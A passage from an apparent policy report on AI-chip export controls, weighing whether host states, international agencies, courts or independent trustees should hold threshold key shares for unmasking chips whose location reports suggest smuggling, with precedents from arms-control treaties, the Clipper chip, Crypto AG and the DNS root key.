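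BIS has agents who investigate crimes, so it would probably count as a law-enforcement body. An operator in Shenzhen that answered its questions about a chip could then break Chinese law. A holder in China that contributed to an American opening might also break it, because it would be sending abroad a result computed from a share stored in the country. Even a university or a private trustee would need Beijing's permission, so the Chinese government could effectively veto the use of any share kept in China. An international agency may not count as a foreign law-enforcement body. The article also directs the authorities to handle foreign requests under China's treaties, so a treaty could provide standing approval. Separate Chinese rules require a security assessment before companies export "important data", which might include the chips' daily reports.

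European law has milder versions. The EU's Data Act of 2023 requires cloud providers to take steps to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU where this would conflict with EU or national law. Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation limits the effect of foreign orders for personal data unless the orders rest on an international agreement, though a chip's serial number will seldom be personal data. A French law of 1968, extended in 1980, makes it a crime to supply commercial or technical information as evidence for foreign proceedings except through the channels that treaties provide. The US Supreme Court held in 1987, in a case involving the aircraft maker Aérospatiale, that the French law does not stop an American court from ordering a company to hand over such evidence, so a company can face a penalty whichever government it obeys.

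Huizenga's bill would leave the Commerce Secretary to explain how tracking rules apply in countries with such laws. The agreement on bank data went further, because the European Union treats a company as having met all its other legal duties in the EU concerning the transfer once Europol has approved the request and the company has delivered the data. This protection may be the best reason for an operator or the holder of a share to want the host involved. The host could provide it by approving a whole class of openings, without deciding on each report.

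These laws don't reach shares held outside the country, and the holders of those shares can open any report that has already left. The host's remaining option is to forbid reports from leaving, so that those holders have none to open.

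## Could an international agency hold the key?

A host state that forbids sending reports to a rival's ministry might still let them go to an international agency it belongs to. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) already check whether states keep their promises on weapons. A similar agency could make decisions that no single state controls. It would also have technical staff able to repeat a doubtful location test, and rules on what those staff may tell their own governments.

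### Who keeps the share and who decides

Such an agency has a secretariat, the permanent staff under a director-general, and a council, a committee of member states. A treaty could let the secretariat hold an opening share and let the council decide when to use it. But if only a written rule requires the council's approval, the secretariat can use its share without a vote, so whoever controls the secretariat effectively decides when the share is used.

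A single powerful member may be able to control an international agency. According to Mathews, an Australian who helped draft the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States accused the OPCW's director-general, José Bustani, of poor management in late 2001, and a special session of the member states voted to remove him in April 2002. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but by then Bustani had a successor. A director-general who might lose the job over one refusal is a weak check on the largest members.

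Separating the two powers cryptographically would be safer. With message-dependent opening, the council could hold the admitter's key and the secretariat a share of the opener's key, so that neither could open a report without the other.

### Starting and stopping an inspection

Arms control offers two opposite rules for how such a council might vote. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a surprise visit, or challenge inspection, goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member council votes to stop it. The council may stop an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. The international lawyer Masahiko Asada calls this a "red light" formula and points out that absent and abstaining members in effect support the inspection.

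Under the *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996), an on-site inspection can go ahead only if at least 30 of the council's 51 members vote for it within 96 hours of the request. Nobody has used this rule, because the treaty is not in force. All 44 states on a list must ratify it first, and several, including the United States and China, have not.

Stopping a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty takes 31 votes, which is three-quarters of the 41-member council, rounded up. Both the chemical treaty and the CTBT bar the accuser and the accused from voting, but set the majority as a number or fraction of the full council. If both states are council members, their missing votes therefore make an inspection harder to stop under the chemical treaty and harder to approve under the CTBT.

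| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|
| Votes that decide | 31 of 41 against | 30 of 51 in favour |
| Time to vote | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Members who can keep an inspection alive | 11, by not voting against | 30, by voting in favour |
| Members who can stop it | 31, by voting against | 22, by not voting in favour |
| Effect of staying away | Helps the inspection | Hurts the inspection |
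| Other members needed, if accuser and accused both sit on the council | 9 to keep it alive | 20 to stop it |

Suppose a third of the council wants an inspection, a third opposes it and a third stays away. The inspection would go ahead under the chemical weapons rule but not under the nuclear one. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) lists 12 members of the OPCW's council that were likely to have supported an inspection of Syria in 2018. Those 12 would have been enough, but the nuclear rule would have required at least 18 more.

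### From votes to keys

A designer could build thresholds like these into the council's key by giving each member state one share. With 41 shares and a threshold of 11, it takes 31 refusals (41 − 11 + 1) to block an approval, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. With 51 shares and a threshold of 30, it takes 22, as under the CTBT. Apart from the ban on voting by the accuser and the accused, the second key matches its treaty rule exactly. The first key differs from its rule because a challenge inspection goes ahead if every council member stays silent, whereas the key does nothing until 11 states contribute their shares. Counting silence as approval would require a custodian with a working key, presumably the secretariat, as it would for a silent host.

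Another drawback of the 11-of-41 key is that 11 allied governments could approve an opening among themselves without calling a meeting. They would still need the secretariat and the other share holders to carry it out.

Neither treaty's council was expected to vote often. The invented location test described earlier flagged 5,945 reports. If those arrived over a year, the council would have to vote about 16 times a day. Each vote could also warn a smuggler. Under the CTBT, the director-general sends an inspection request to the accused state within six hours and to all other members within 24. If each of 51 delegations had a 1% chance of leaking a request, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99⁵¹, or about 40%.

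The council would do better to approve a class of reports in advance, such as those that place a chip in a forbidden country twice in one week, and leave individual cases to the secretariat. The CTBT already combines voting rules in a similar way. An inspection needs 30 votes to start. After the inspectors' first progress report, it continues unless 26 members vote to end it, but drilling needs 26 votes in favour. For chips, 30 votes could authorise a class of openings and 26 could end the authorisation. Since a token can't be recalled once the secretariat has it, each token should cover a short period, such as a week.

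Both treaties also allow penalties for abusive requests. The OPCW's council can consider charging the accuser for the inspection. The CTBT's council could suspend a state's right to request inspections, or its right to sit on the council. An agency could do the same to a state that keeps asking for openings that reveal no violation. It would have to allow for honest mistakes, though, since even a good location test produces many false alarms.

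### Why nobody has asked for a challenge inspection

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 28 years, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members have instead asked for specially arranged missions in places including Syria, Iraq, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

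One explanation is that an accuser has to give its reasons, which may expose its spies. In 2000, the United States publicly accused Iran of keeping chemical weapons but never requested an inspection, and Greengarden cites the arms control expert Jonathan Tucker's view that Washington may have wanted to protect its sources. This should be less of a problem for chips, because the suspicious report is itself evidence that every member can check. Data from the CTBT's shared monitoring stations, described in the Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt* (2026), can similarly support a request for an inspection.

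The accused may also retaliate with a request of its own. Greengarden suggests that several states could accuse jointly to spread the risk. Retaliation would be easier with chips, because asking for an opening takes no inspectors or aircraft. If inspectors find nothing, a guilty government may also claim to have been cleared. An opening could not clear anyone, because it only identifies the chip that signed.

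Governments may also prefer not to confront each other. A book review from NDU Press (2018) discusses two authors who criticise the IAEA and the OPCW for not using special or challenge inspections, and objects that member states may not want them to. The OPCW's staff could not have started a challenge inspection anyway, because only a member state can request one. A chip agency could let its secretariat make requests, so that no government had to accuse another. But the secretariat would then be able to make requests, hold a share of the key and probably see the result, which is a strong reason to keep the council's key separate.

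A power may deter violations even if it is never used. Asada thinks deterrence is the main purpose of challenge inspections, and it is impossible to count the violations they prevented. But they did not deter Syria. In June 2026 its authorities declared sites and munitions that the Assad government had concealed, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group.

### A request that met a refusal

The IAEA can request a special inspection on its own initiative if it considers the information from a state inadequate. In 1992 North Korea told the agency that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. The agency's analysis of samples suggested that North Korea had done so several times. In February 1993 the director-general, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of two sites at Yongbyon that seemed to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites.

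The agency's board, made up of member states, supported Blix after seeing American satellite photographs of the sites. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board reported the country to the UN Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production but postponed the inspection for years, and the agency never carried it out.

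The IAEA had the right to go in, but North Korea could refuse it entry. With an opening key, an agency could learn which chip had signed a report without the suspect state's consent, provided it already had the report and enough shares of the key were outside that state's control. The state could still refuse to let anyone see the chip, and it could stop all its chips from reporting. But identifying the chip may be enough to expose a reseller in another country.

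### What an agency may tell its members

Identifying a chip could reveal a military buyer, so members would care a great deal about what the agency does with the buyer's name. The two inspection treaties are poor models because under both, the inspection report goes to every member state. The CTBT does let the inspected state ask within 48 hours that unrelated information stay inside the secretariat. If a chip agency also sent its reports to every member, unmasking one chip could reveal its buyer to dozens of governments.

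The IAEA's rules are closer to what an opening scheme needs. Its standard safeguards agreement bars the agency from passing what it learns to any state, and its staff may not take instructions from governments. Each year the agency publishes conclusions about groups of countries, such as that their declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use, but not the inventories behind those conclusions. But the agreement does let the agency share information with its board, on which 35 governments sit, and its restricted reports on Iran have often reached the press within hours. So a chip agency's council should receive only totals and conclusions, and chip names should stay with the few officials who need them.

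### Spies among the inspectors

Confidentiality rules don't stop a government from using an agency as cover. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created in 1991 to disarm Iraq, relied on member states for intelligence and equipment. Two of its operations led to accusations of spying, and the evidence for each accusation differs.

In the first, the United States helped UNSCOM listen to the Iraqi security services that were hiding weapons. The Clinton administration confirmed this, and an article reposted by the Global Policy Forum reported that British and Israeli analysts had helped interpret the recordings. The dispute was over what else Washington had used the recordings for. In January 1999 the journalist Barton Gellman reported in *UNSCOM colluded with US* that confidants of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan said he had obtained convincing evidence,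 in his view, that the inspectors had aided American efforts to undermine the Iraqi regime. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999) records that Annan's spokesman rejected this description of his views. Other reports, summarised by Arms Control Today, claimed that information from the eavesdropping had helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes of December 1998. Asked whether his team were spies, UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, said "Absolutely not!", according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999).

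The second operation was worse, if the account is right. Gellman (1999) reported that for three years American agents had used UNSCOM as cover to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without its knowledge. American technicians had allegedly hidden antennas in equipment they installed for the inspectors, to pick up messages between commanders and their units that had nothing to do with banned weapons (Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*). The sources were unnamed officials and classified documents. A White House spokesman would not say whether Washington had kept UNSCOM in the dark, but insisted that everything the United States did was to support it, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

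An intelligence official told Time magazine that the information had "helped us only moderately". The harm to inspections was greater. Sellström, a former UNSCOM chief inspector, writes in *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria* that reliance on Western staff and intelligence contributed to a belief that inspection bodies serve the West. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in 1999.

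### Guarding the agency's share

One safeguard is to employ the staff directly. Governments lent UNSCOM many of its experts and kept paying them, whereas its successor put its inspectors on the UN payroll. This helps, but Blix, who led the new body, still could not rule out spies on his team, according to a Reuters report cited by the Institute for Public Accuracy. A chip agency would find it especially hard to recruit neutral experts, since many of the people who understand AI chips work for American or Chinese companies. The agency could also limit how long staff serve, but the OPCW, which generally lets inspectors stay for no more than seven years, says its limit makes it hard to keep the necessary skills, and it has begun rehiring former inspectors.

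The agency can also divide its own share. Because a share is a number, Shamir's method can split it again, for example among five officials from different regions, any three of whom can use it together. A government that recruits one of them then gains nothing. Given the hidden antennas, the officials' machines should also come from different suppliers, since five trustworthy officials are little protection if one country built and maintains all their machines. The machines should never reassemble the share.

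The most useful restriction may be on what the requester learns. The other holders would send their contributions only to the agency. It would identify the chip, ask its operator to account for it, and tell the requester only whether the operator had done so. In the invented example, the 4,995 false alarms would then expose honest operators to the agency but not to the US government.

A yes-or-no answer is safe only if the treaty fixes the question. Someone who could choose the questions could ask whether the chip's serial number is in the first half of the list, then in the first quarter, and so on. Twenty such answers would identify one chip among a million (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). The answer to a fixed question would suit states that only want to know whether a rival is complying. But an export-control investigator needs the reseller's name, so the agency would have to release it once the operator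 had failed to account for the chip.

### Speed, cost and the wait for a treaty

The secretariat could apply its share within minutes, so most of the delay would come from the council. The OPCW's 12-hour limit would fit within the two days that seemed tolerable for a host's reply, but the CTBT's 96 hours would not. If the council approved classes of reports in advance, neither limit would delay individual cases.

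A visit after the opening would take much longer. The OPCW can send investigators in under 24 hours, according to the International Peace Institute (2017), but they also have to get in. By May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 members had not named an entry point for inspectors. In a challenge inspection, the inspected state can take about 120 hours to let the team in after learning the location. Asada cites experts who think this delay is acceptable because traces of chemical weapons are hard to remove. Servers leave no such traces, and a truck can take them away in an afternoon. In Syria in 2017, according to Greengarden, the government admitted inspectors to one research centre more than five weeks after the OPCW announced the visit.

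An agency that only guarded a share and handled requests would be cheap. Fifty employees at €200,000 each, including overheads, would cost €10 million a year, though both figures are guesses. The OPCW, which has inspectors and laboratories, had a budget of about €76 million in 2005, according to Mathews. Relying on large contributors may be a bigger problem than the total cost. The CTBT divides its costs by the United Nations scale, under which the United States and China currently pay about 42% between them. A member two years behind on its payments would lose its vote, but the agency would still lack the money.

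Creating the agency could take years. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997, while the CTBT has still not entered into force after 30 years. The Security Council can act much faster, and UNSCOM's inspectors were working in Iraq within months, but any of the five permanent members could veto the creation of such a body. Temporary bodies also lose time getting started. Sellström estimates that the team assigned to identify who carried out chemical attacks in Syria worked effectively for only about six months of each mandate, because it had no permanent trained staff.

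Chips could start reporting before the agency exists, since the first share holders can add a share for it later. But those holders could still open reports without the agency unless they also raised the threshold and destroyed their old shares, and the agency would have to trust that they had done so. A new opening key would solve the problem for new chips, but the first holders could still open reports from chips that kept the old key.

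## Could courts or independent trustees hold it?

Courts don't have to wait for a treaty, and in many countries they already decide whether officials may search a building or tap a telephone. The judge signs the order and the police carry it out. The same division would suit an AI chip scheme, with a court authorizing each opening but not holding an opening share. A court that held a share would have to run secure machines day and night, and it might later have to rule on an opening it had taken part in.

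### An order that a machine can check

A paper order protects an operator only if the share holders insist on seeing it. The Clipper chip had a weaker check. The Department of Justice (1994) announced that an agency wanting a chip's key would write to the two bodies that shared it, known as escrow agents, and certify that it had lawful authority for a wiretap. The agency had to name the source of that authority and a lawyer on the case had to vouch for it, but the escrow agents heard only from the requesting side.

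A digital signature would let the share holders check the court's approval themselves. The requester would show the judge the suspicious report and the evidence. The judge would then sign a short order that identifies the report, names who may read the result and gives an expiry date. Each holder's machine would check the signature and, if the order is valid, apply its share to that report only.

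Anyone who controls enough of the machines to reach the threshold could still remove the check. Message-dependent opening prevents this by making the court's approval part of the decryption. Watanabe and Emura observe that the token in earlier schemes can be viewed as a signature, so the judge's signature on the chip's statement would be the remaining key needed for decryption. But the chip must encrypt its identity for a particular court in advance, so replacing that court would require new firmware. A signature used as a key also can't expire or limit who reads the result. A cautious designer would use both the check and message-dependent opening.

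A court's approval also makes it safer for BIS to hide a report's contents from the share holders by scrambling it before sending it out. A judge could confirm that the scrambled version matches the original and then sign the scrambled version. The holders would then know that a court had approved the opening without knowing whose chip was involved.

The drawback is the court's veto. With the 10% risks assumed earlier, requiring a court as well as three of five holders made about 11% of justified openings fail. The court could divide its own signing key among three judges, any two of whom can sign. Fewer than two judges would then be available with probability

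3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

and the share of justified openings that fail would drop to about 3.6%. The chance of a wrongful opening would also fall, from 0.0009 to about 0.0002. Both figures are optimistic, since judges of one court share clerks, computers and opinions.

A public log could make it harder to hide openings. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) examines "transparent decryption", in which trustees help decrypt a message only if the request verifiably appears in a log that nobody can secretly edit. People who can't get consistent data from the log should assume that someone has decrypted their messages. Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems*, go further and make decryption mathematically depend on a logged warrant. Every chip report would be sent before the warrant, and applying this method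 to such messages requires a kind of encryption that is still impractical.

If operators can read the log, guilty ones will also be warned that their reports have been opened. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) addresses the same conflict between accountability and secrecy in American surveillance cases, where one judge had proposed publishing a cover sheet with a few facts about each sealed order. A chip log could show immediately that a court had approved opening a report, and identify the report 90 days later.

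### National judges and foreign operators

American federal judges serve for life and the president can't dismiss them, so a US court could restrain BIS more than another US agency could. But it would still apply American law, which Congress can change. Courts elsewhere may restrain their governments less. In 2017 the president of China's Supreme People's Court publicly told judges to resist the Western idea of judicial independence. An assessment of who has effective control should therefore count a Chinese court's approval as Beijing's.

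Washington could also argue that an opening needs no judge. It resembles asking a telephone company who owns a number, which the FBI can do by national security letter, a written demand that no court has to approve. According to the Department of Justice (2026), the FBI used 7,680 of these letters in 2025 to request only subscriber information, and another 21,523 to request more. An operator would therefore be unwise to assume that American courts will have a role unless the scheme gives them one.

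A foreign operator would have trouble challenging an unmasking in an American court afterwards. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and human rights groups could not challenge a surveillance law because they couldn't show that the government had intercepted or was about to intercept their messages. An operator that never learns its chip was unmasked would have the same problem. Constitutional arguments are also weak, because the Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from American agents.

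A scheme could give foreign operators a hearing in advance by having a security-cleared advocate argue against each request. A partial precedent is the Data Protection Review Court, which the Justice Department created in 2022 for complaints about American surveillance, mainly from Europeans. A special advocate presents the complainant's side, but the complainant never learns whether any surveillance took place. The Attorney General also appoints the judges, which might worry an operator in Malaysia.

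### Does the surveillance court ever refuse?

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court shows how judges treat secret requests when they hear from only one side. It approves surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists, and the Chief Justice picks its members from among federal judges. The Department of Justice reports that in 2025 the government filed 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance, and that the court approved all of them but modified the proposed orders in eight.

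The other count starts at an earlier stage, with the draft that the government must submit at least seven days before it wants a decision. The government may revise or withdraw the draft after hearing the court's objections. The court granted 157 of 257 proposed applications (61%), modified 82 (32%), denied 15 in part (6%) and denied three in full (1%). The 257 also include some applications for physical searches only.

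The court refused only three requests outright in a year, but about four in ten drafts were not approved in their original form. The second figure is better evidence of what the court does, and it makes it hard to call the court a rubber stamp. Critics can object that the judges never hear the other side and that some of the changes may have been trivial. Defenders can reply that an agency that knows its judges can be expected to submit good applications, which would explain why so few are refused.

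Neither count shows whether the court catches false claims. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The court had approved all four applications, and the judges had only the government's account of the facts. A court for AI chips could do somewhat better because it could check the chip's signature and the timing data itself, but it would still depend on the government for an informant's story about a reseller.

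The invented location test flagged 5,945 reports, about 23 times the number of applications proposed to the surveillance court each year. A court deciding whether to unmask chips could require a repeat test before considering a report. If every false alarm came from a passing delay, the repeat would leave about 903 reports from diverted chips and 25 others, still 3.6 times the surveillance court's load. Slow routes would add more. The court would therefore have to approve classes of reports or get far more judges.

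Making requests easier to file could lead to weaker ones. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that having to go to the courthouse used to discourage police from seeking weak warrants, and that electronic applications, now possible in well over half of US states, have removed this restraint. A yearly limit on requests might restore some of it.

The scheme would also need a duty judge who can sign orders at night in an emergency. The US Attorney General can begin emergency surveillance without an order and apply to the court within seven days, and the surveillance stops if the court refuses. A later refusal couldn't undo the unmasking of a chip, because investigators can't forget a name once they have read it.

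### Waiting for another country's court

A court can compel people only within its jurisdiction. If a trustee in Germany held a share and an American prosecutor wanted it used, the prosecutor would probably need mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to obtain evidence under its own law, unless there was a prior agreement. The European Commission puts the average delay for data at about 10 months, according to ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication on electronic evidence. The Commission cites this figure to support its own faster rules, but even a tenth of that delay would be too long to find a shipment while it is still in a warehouse.

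Europol's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* cites differing national procedures and response times as obstacles, and notes that the older European channels were not built for electronic evidence. Under EU rules that apply from August 2026, a judge in one member state can send an order directly to a service provider in another. The provider has 10 days to answer, or eight hours in an emergency. The European Investigation Order, the main earlier method within the EU, could take up to 120 days. Emergencies include imminent threats to a person, according to HaystackID, a company that handles electronic evidence. A diverted chip would seldom qualify, so even under the new rules an answer could take longer than the two days that seemed tolerable for a host's reply.

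A machine in Germany can verify an American judge's signature in milliseconds, but its owner may still need German permission to act on it. An agreement would have to settle in advance whose signatures count and protect the holders who act on them. The EU could shorten its deadlines because its members had already accepted orders from each other's judges. Rival states would find it much harder to accept such orders, and some might insist on a signature from one of their own courts, which would amount to a veto.

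### The people who guard the internet's root key

Independent trustees could hold shares even if a court decides when to use them. The internet has relied on such trustees since 2010. The Domain Name System turns names into the numerical addresses that computers use. A chain of digital signatures, beginning with a single root key, protects its records from forgery. The nonprofit ICANN manages the key through its IANA department and invites outsiders to take part whenever the key is used.

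The key is kept at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Each site has seven outside "crypto officers", according to slides by one of them, Ondřej Filip, and at least three must attend each ceremony. Another seven people hold recovery shares, and it reportedly takes five of them to rebuild the key after a disaster. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists a recovery holder from Trinidad and Tobago, a former officer from Benin, and substitutes from Morocco, Taiwan and the Palestinian territories, among others.

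The two thresholds are suited to different dangers. Suppose again that each person has a 10% chance of being absent and a 10% chance of being compromised by an attacker.

| Threshold | Chance that too few take part | Chance that an attacker gets enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 (ceremonies) | 0.02% | 2.6% |
| 5 of 7 (recovery) | 2.6% | 0.02% |

Ceremonies can safely use the lower threshold because they also need ICANN's staff and take place on camera inside a vault. Opening shares used to answer requests remotely lack these protections.

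The ceremonies are unusually public for the handling of a secret key. IANA's *DNSSEC Information* provides their scripts, audit logs and photographs, along with certificates from outside auditors. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), a participant's account, says the devices that hold the key never connect to a network and can destroy it if they detect tampering. It describes having outsiders witness the ceremonies as a way to maintain public trust.

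But the outsiders have less control than you would expect from the numbers. The crypto officers take home metal keys, not parts of the root key. The metal keys open deposit boxes holding the smartcards that activate the devices. When the pandemic stopped travel in April 2020, several officers sent their metal keys to ICANN's staff, who opened the boxes while the officers watched by video. That was a sensible way to keep the internet running, but it also shows that the people in the building can operate the system once they can open the boxes. Both buildings are in the United States, so a court order and a locksmith might be enough to gain that access. Trustees for AI chips should keep their shares in their own countries, on machines that they control.

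The work is also uncontroversial. A typical ceremony is held to sign the working keys that the root will use for the next three months, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, and there are usually four a year. The participants check that everyone follows the script. They don't have to decide whether a Thai company is lying, and no government gains much if a trustee misses a ceremony. The record is good evidence that volunteers from many countries can guard a key for more than 15 years, but it is little evidence of how they would act if Washington and Beijing were both pressing them about the same request.

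### The agents Clipper chose

According to the Department of Justice, the US government chose Clipper's two escrow agents for their ability to protect sensitive information and respond quickly. Those criteria were reasonable, but they didn't include independence from the president, and both agents were under him. NIST's *Responses to Questions from the Senate Subcommittee on Technology and the Law* (1994) records that by June 1994 officials were looking for alternatives outside the Cabinet departments. Asked why foreigners would buy the chips, NIST suggested that likely government customers would be countries that had little technical expertise and didn't see the United States as a main threat. An AI chip scheme would have to persuade countries that do see the United States as a main threat.

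Only one commercial telephone ever included the chip, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, so the arrangement got little commercial testing. The choice of agents was one of several objections, so a more independent pair might not have saved it.

### A Swiss company with American owners

A private body in a neutral country would avoid Clipper's obvious fault, but foreign governments could still secretly control it, as they did Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines. Swissinfo reports that more than 100 countries bought the company's machines. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, secretly took over the company, which sold many customers machines with encryption that its owners could break. The BND left in 1993, and the CIA continued the operation.

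The Swiss authorities did not expose the company. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), which translates a parliamentary committee's findings, says the Swiss foreign intelligence service knew about the ownership from the autumn of 1993. The service later used the weaknesses itself, with American consent. Only its chiefs and at most two other employees knew. Federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 but had to stop before they could establish who owned it. No defence minister learned about the ownership until 2019.

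Being based in a neutral country is therefore weak evidence that a trustee is independent. The host government may not know who owns the trustee, or may know and benefit from the secret. The committee found that Swiss law allowed a foreign agency to use a Swiss company to spy on other countries, as long as the agency worked with the Swiss intelligence service.

Customers who could examine the machines were better protected. The committee believes that Crypto AG never sold weak devices to the Swiss authorities, who could inspect or influence the designs. But another Swiss manufacturer, which the broadcaster SRF identified as Omnisec, did sell insecure equipment to federal agencies. Officials discovered this only some years later, so a right to inspect helps only if someone competent uses it.

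### Testing a trustee

These cases suggest questions that states could settle before giving anyone a share. The requirements in the table are one possible set.

| Test | What an agreement could require | What can otherwise go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Name the people who ultimately control the trustee, and let every party inspect its machines | A rival's intelligence service owns it, as with Crypto AG |
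| Funding | Pay several years in advance, from more than one side | A refusal costs the trustee next year's budget |
| Jurisdiction | Keep the shares that any one state can seize or command below the threshold | Trustees from many countries depend on one country's buildings, as with the root key |
| Appointment | Let each side reject a candidate | One government chooses everyone, as with Clipper |
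| Removal | Fix the term, and require both sides to agree on dismissal for misconduct | A powerful state replaces a trustee who refuses |
| Liability | Penalise unapproved openings and the refusal of valid orders | The trustee loses nothing by always agreeing, or always refusing |

Jurisdiction is the easiest test to state in numbers. In a 3-of-5 scheme, no government should have power over more than two trustees. The count has to include power exerted through a trustee's employer, cloud provider and, as far as possible, family at home. A Kenyan engineer who works for an American company could count towards the American total.

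Few existing institutions would pass every test. A large accounting firm has secure offices in many countries but may earn fees from Nvidia or its customers. A university may depend on government research grants. A new foundation could avoid both problems if its founders gave it enough money at the start. Clipper's escrow facilities were expected to cost $14 million to set up and about $16 million a year to run, in 1994 dollars. A single trustee with one share should need much less. A $75 million endowment earning 4% would provide $3 million a year without anyone having to approve a budget.

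Liability rules matter because trustees will try hardest to avoid the mistake that costs them more. If an operator can sue over a wrongful unmasking but nobody can sue over a wrongful refusal, a cautious trustee will refuse whenever it is in doubt. Requiring a court order would make this problem easier to handle. The law could protect a trustee from lawsuits when it acts on a valid order, and penalize it for helping to unmask a chip without one or for missing an order's deadline. The trustee would then have to check that the order was genuine, but not judge the accusation.

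## Which mix suits one country's export controls?

A government that enforces its own export law can choose the share holders itself and doesn't need neutral trustees to satisfy a rival. Above all, it needs to unmask a chip quickly, while the rest of the shipment is still within reach. Nobody who might warn the smuggler should know about the unmasking beforehand, and a host state that protects the smuggler must not be able to block it. Speed and secrecy favour having few share holders, but the scheme also needs enough of them to restrain the government so that lawful buyers accept the chips.

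Waiting for approval can let large shipments through. In the $2.5 billion case involving servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro, prosecutors allege that more than half a billion dollars' worth went to China between April and mid-May 2025 (Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, 2026, *US charges three tied to Super Micro Computer with helping smuggle billions*). That is about $11 million a day, so at that rate a two-week wait would let through another $160 million worth of servers.

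### How much gets through

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, gives the most detailed public estimate of smuggling. Its median estimate is that computing power equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power but only 3% of the world's. Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Smuggling could be a small share of Nvidia's sales even if the controls are failing.

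Epoch made the estimate in two ways and blended the results. The first starts from known allegations of diverted or missing chips, which add up to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents, and scales them up to account for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each one handles. The medians were 530,000 and 700,000, respectively. Their similarity offers limited reassurance, because the first depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch's median guess for that share is about 25%, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, while a footnote gives 10% to 60%.

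Other estimates are just as uncertain. CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, claimed in November 2026 that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* puts this at 1.5 million B200 chips or 2.1 million older H200s. Either number is above Epoch's range, since a B200 has more than twice the computing power of an H100. Smuggling in 2026 may explain part of the gap, but SemiAnalysis has not disclosed how many chips it counted.

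### How smuggling comes to light

Some of the best-known cases began when somebody compared two lists, and none seems to have begun with a signed report from a chip. Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. Trade statistics show a similar gap. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Gaps like these suggest that hardware has gone missing, but they don't identify it. They can also have innocent causes, such as chips waiting in a warehouse, and Epoch's model allows that nobody may have diverted any of Megaspeed's missing chips.

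Other investigators start in China. C4ADS (2026) found diverted chips in six months of government records and says its count almost certainly understates the true volume. The Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 banned B300 chips inside China Telecom's network but couldn't tell where they physically were, according to Tom's Hardware.

Bloomberg had more luck with the Gigabyte rack in Shanghai, whose 72 Blackwell chips it identified from serial numbers in Chinese documents. Within three days of Bloomberg's report of 27 November 2026, Gigabyte had traced the numbers to a shipment it made to its Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Getting the serial numbers took longer, about a year. An opening key could supply them in a night if the chips were sending reports.

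### One late report, four mixes

Suppose BIS has licensed 100 servers, with eight chips each, for a cloud company's data centre in Johor, Malaysia, about 25 km from Singapore. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* reports that a recent US indictment values 27 servers at about $7.6 million. At that price, these 100 would be worth roughly $28 million. Each server sends one anonymous report a day, marked only "licensed for Malaysia". Each server also normally answers a timing signal from Singapore within 3 milliseconds, but one night 100 replies take 41 milliseconds.

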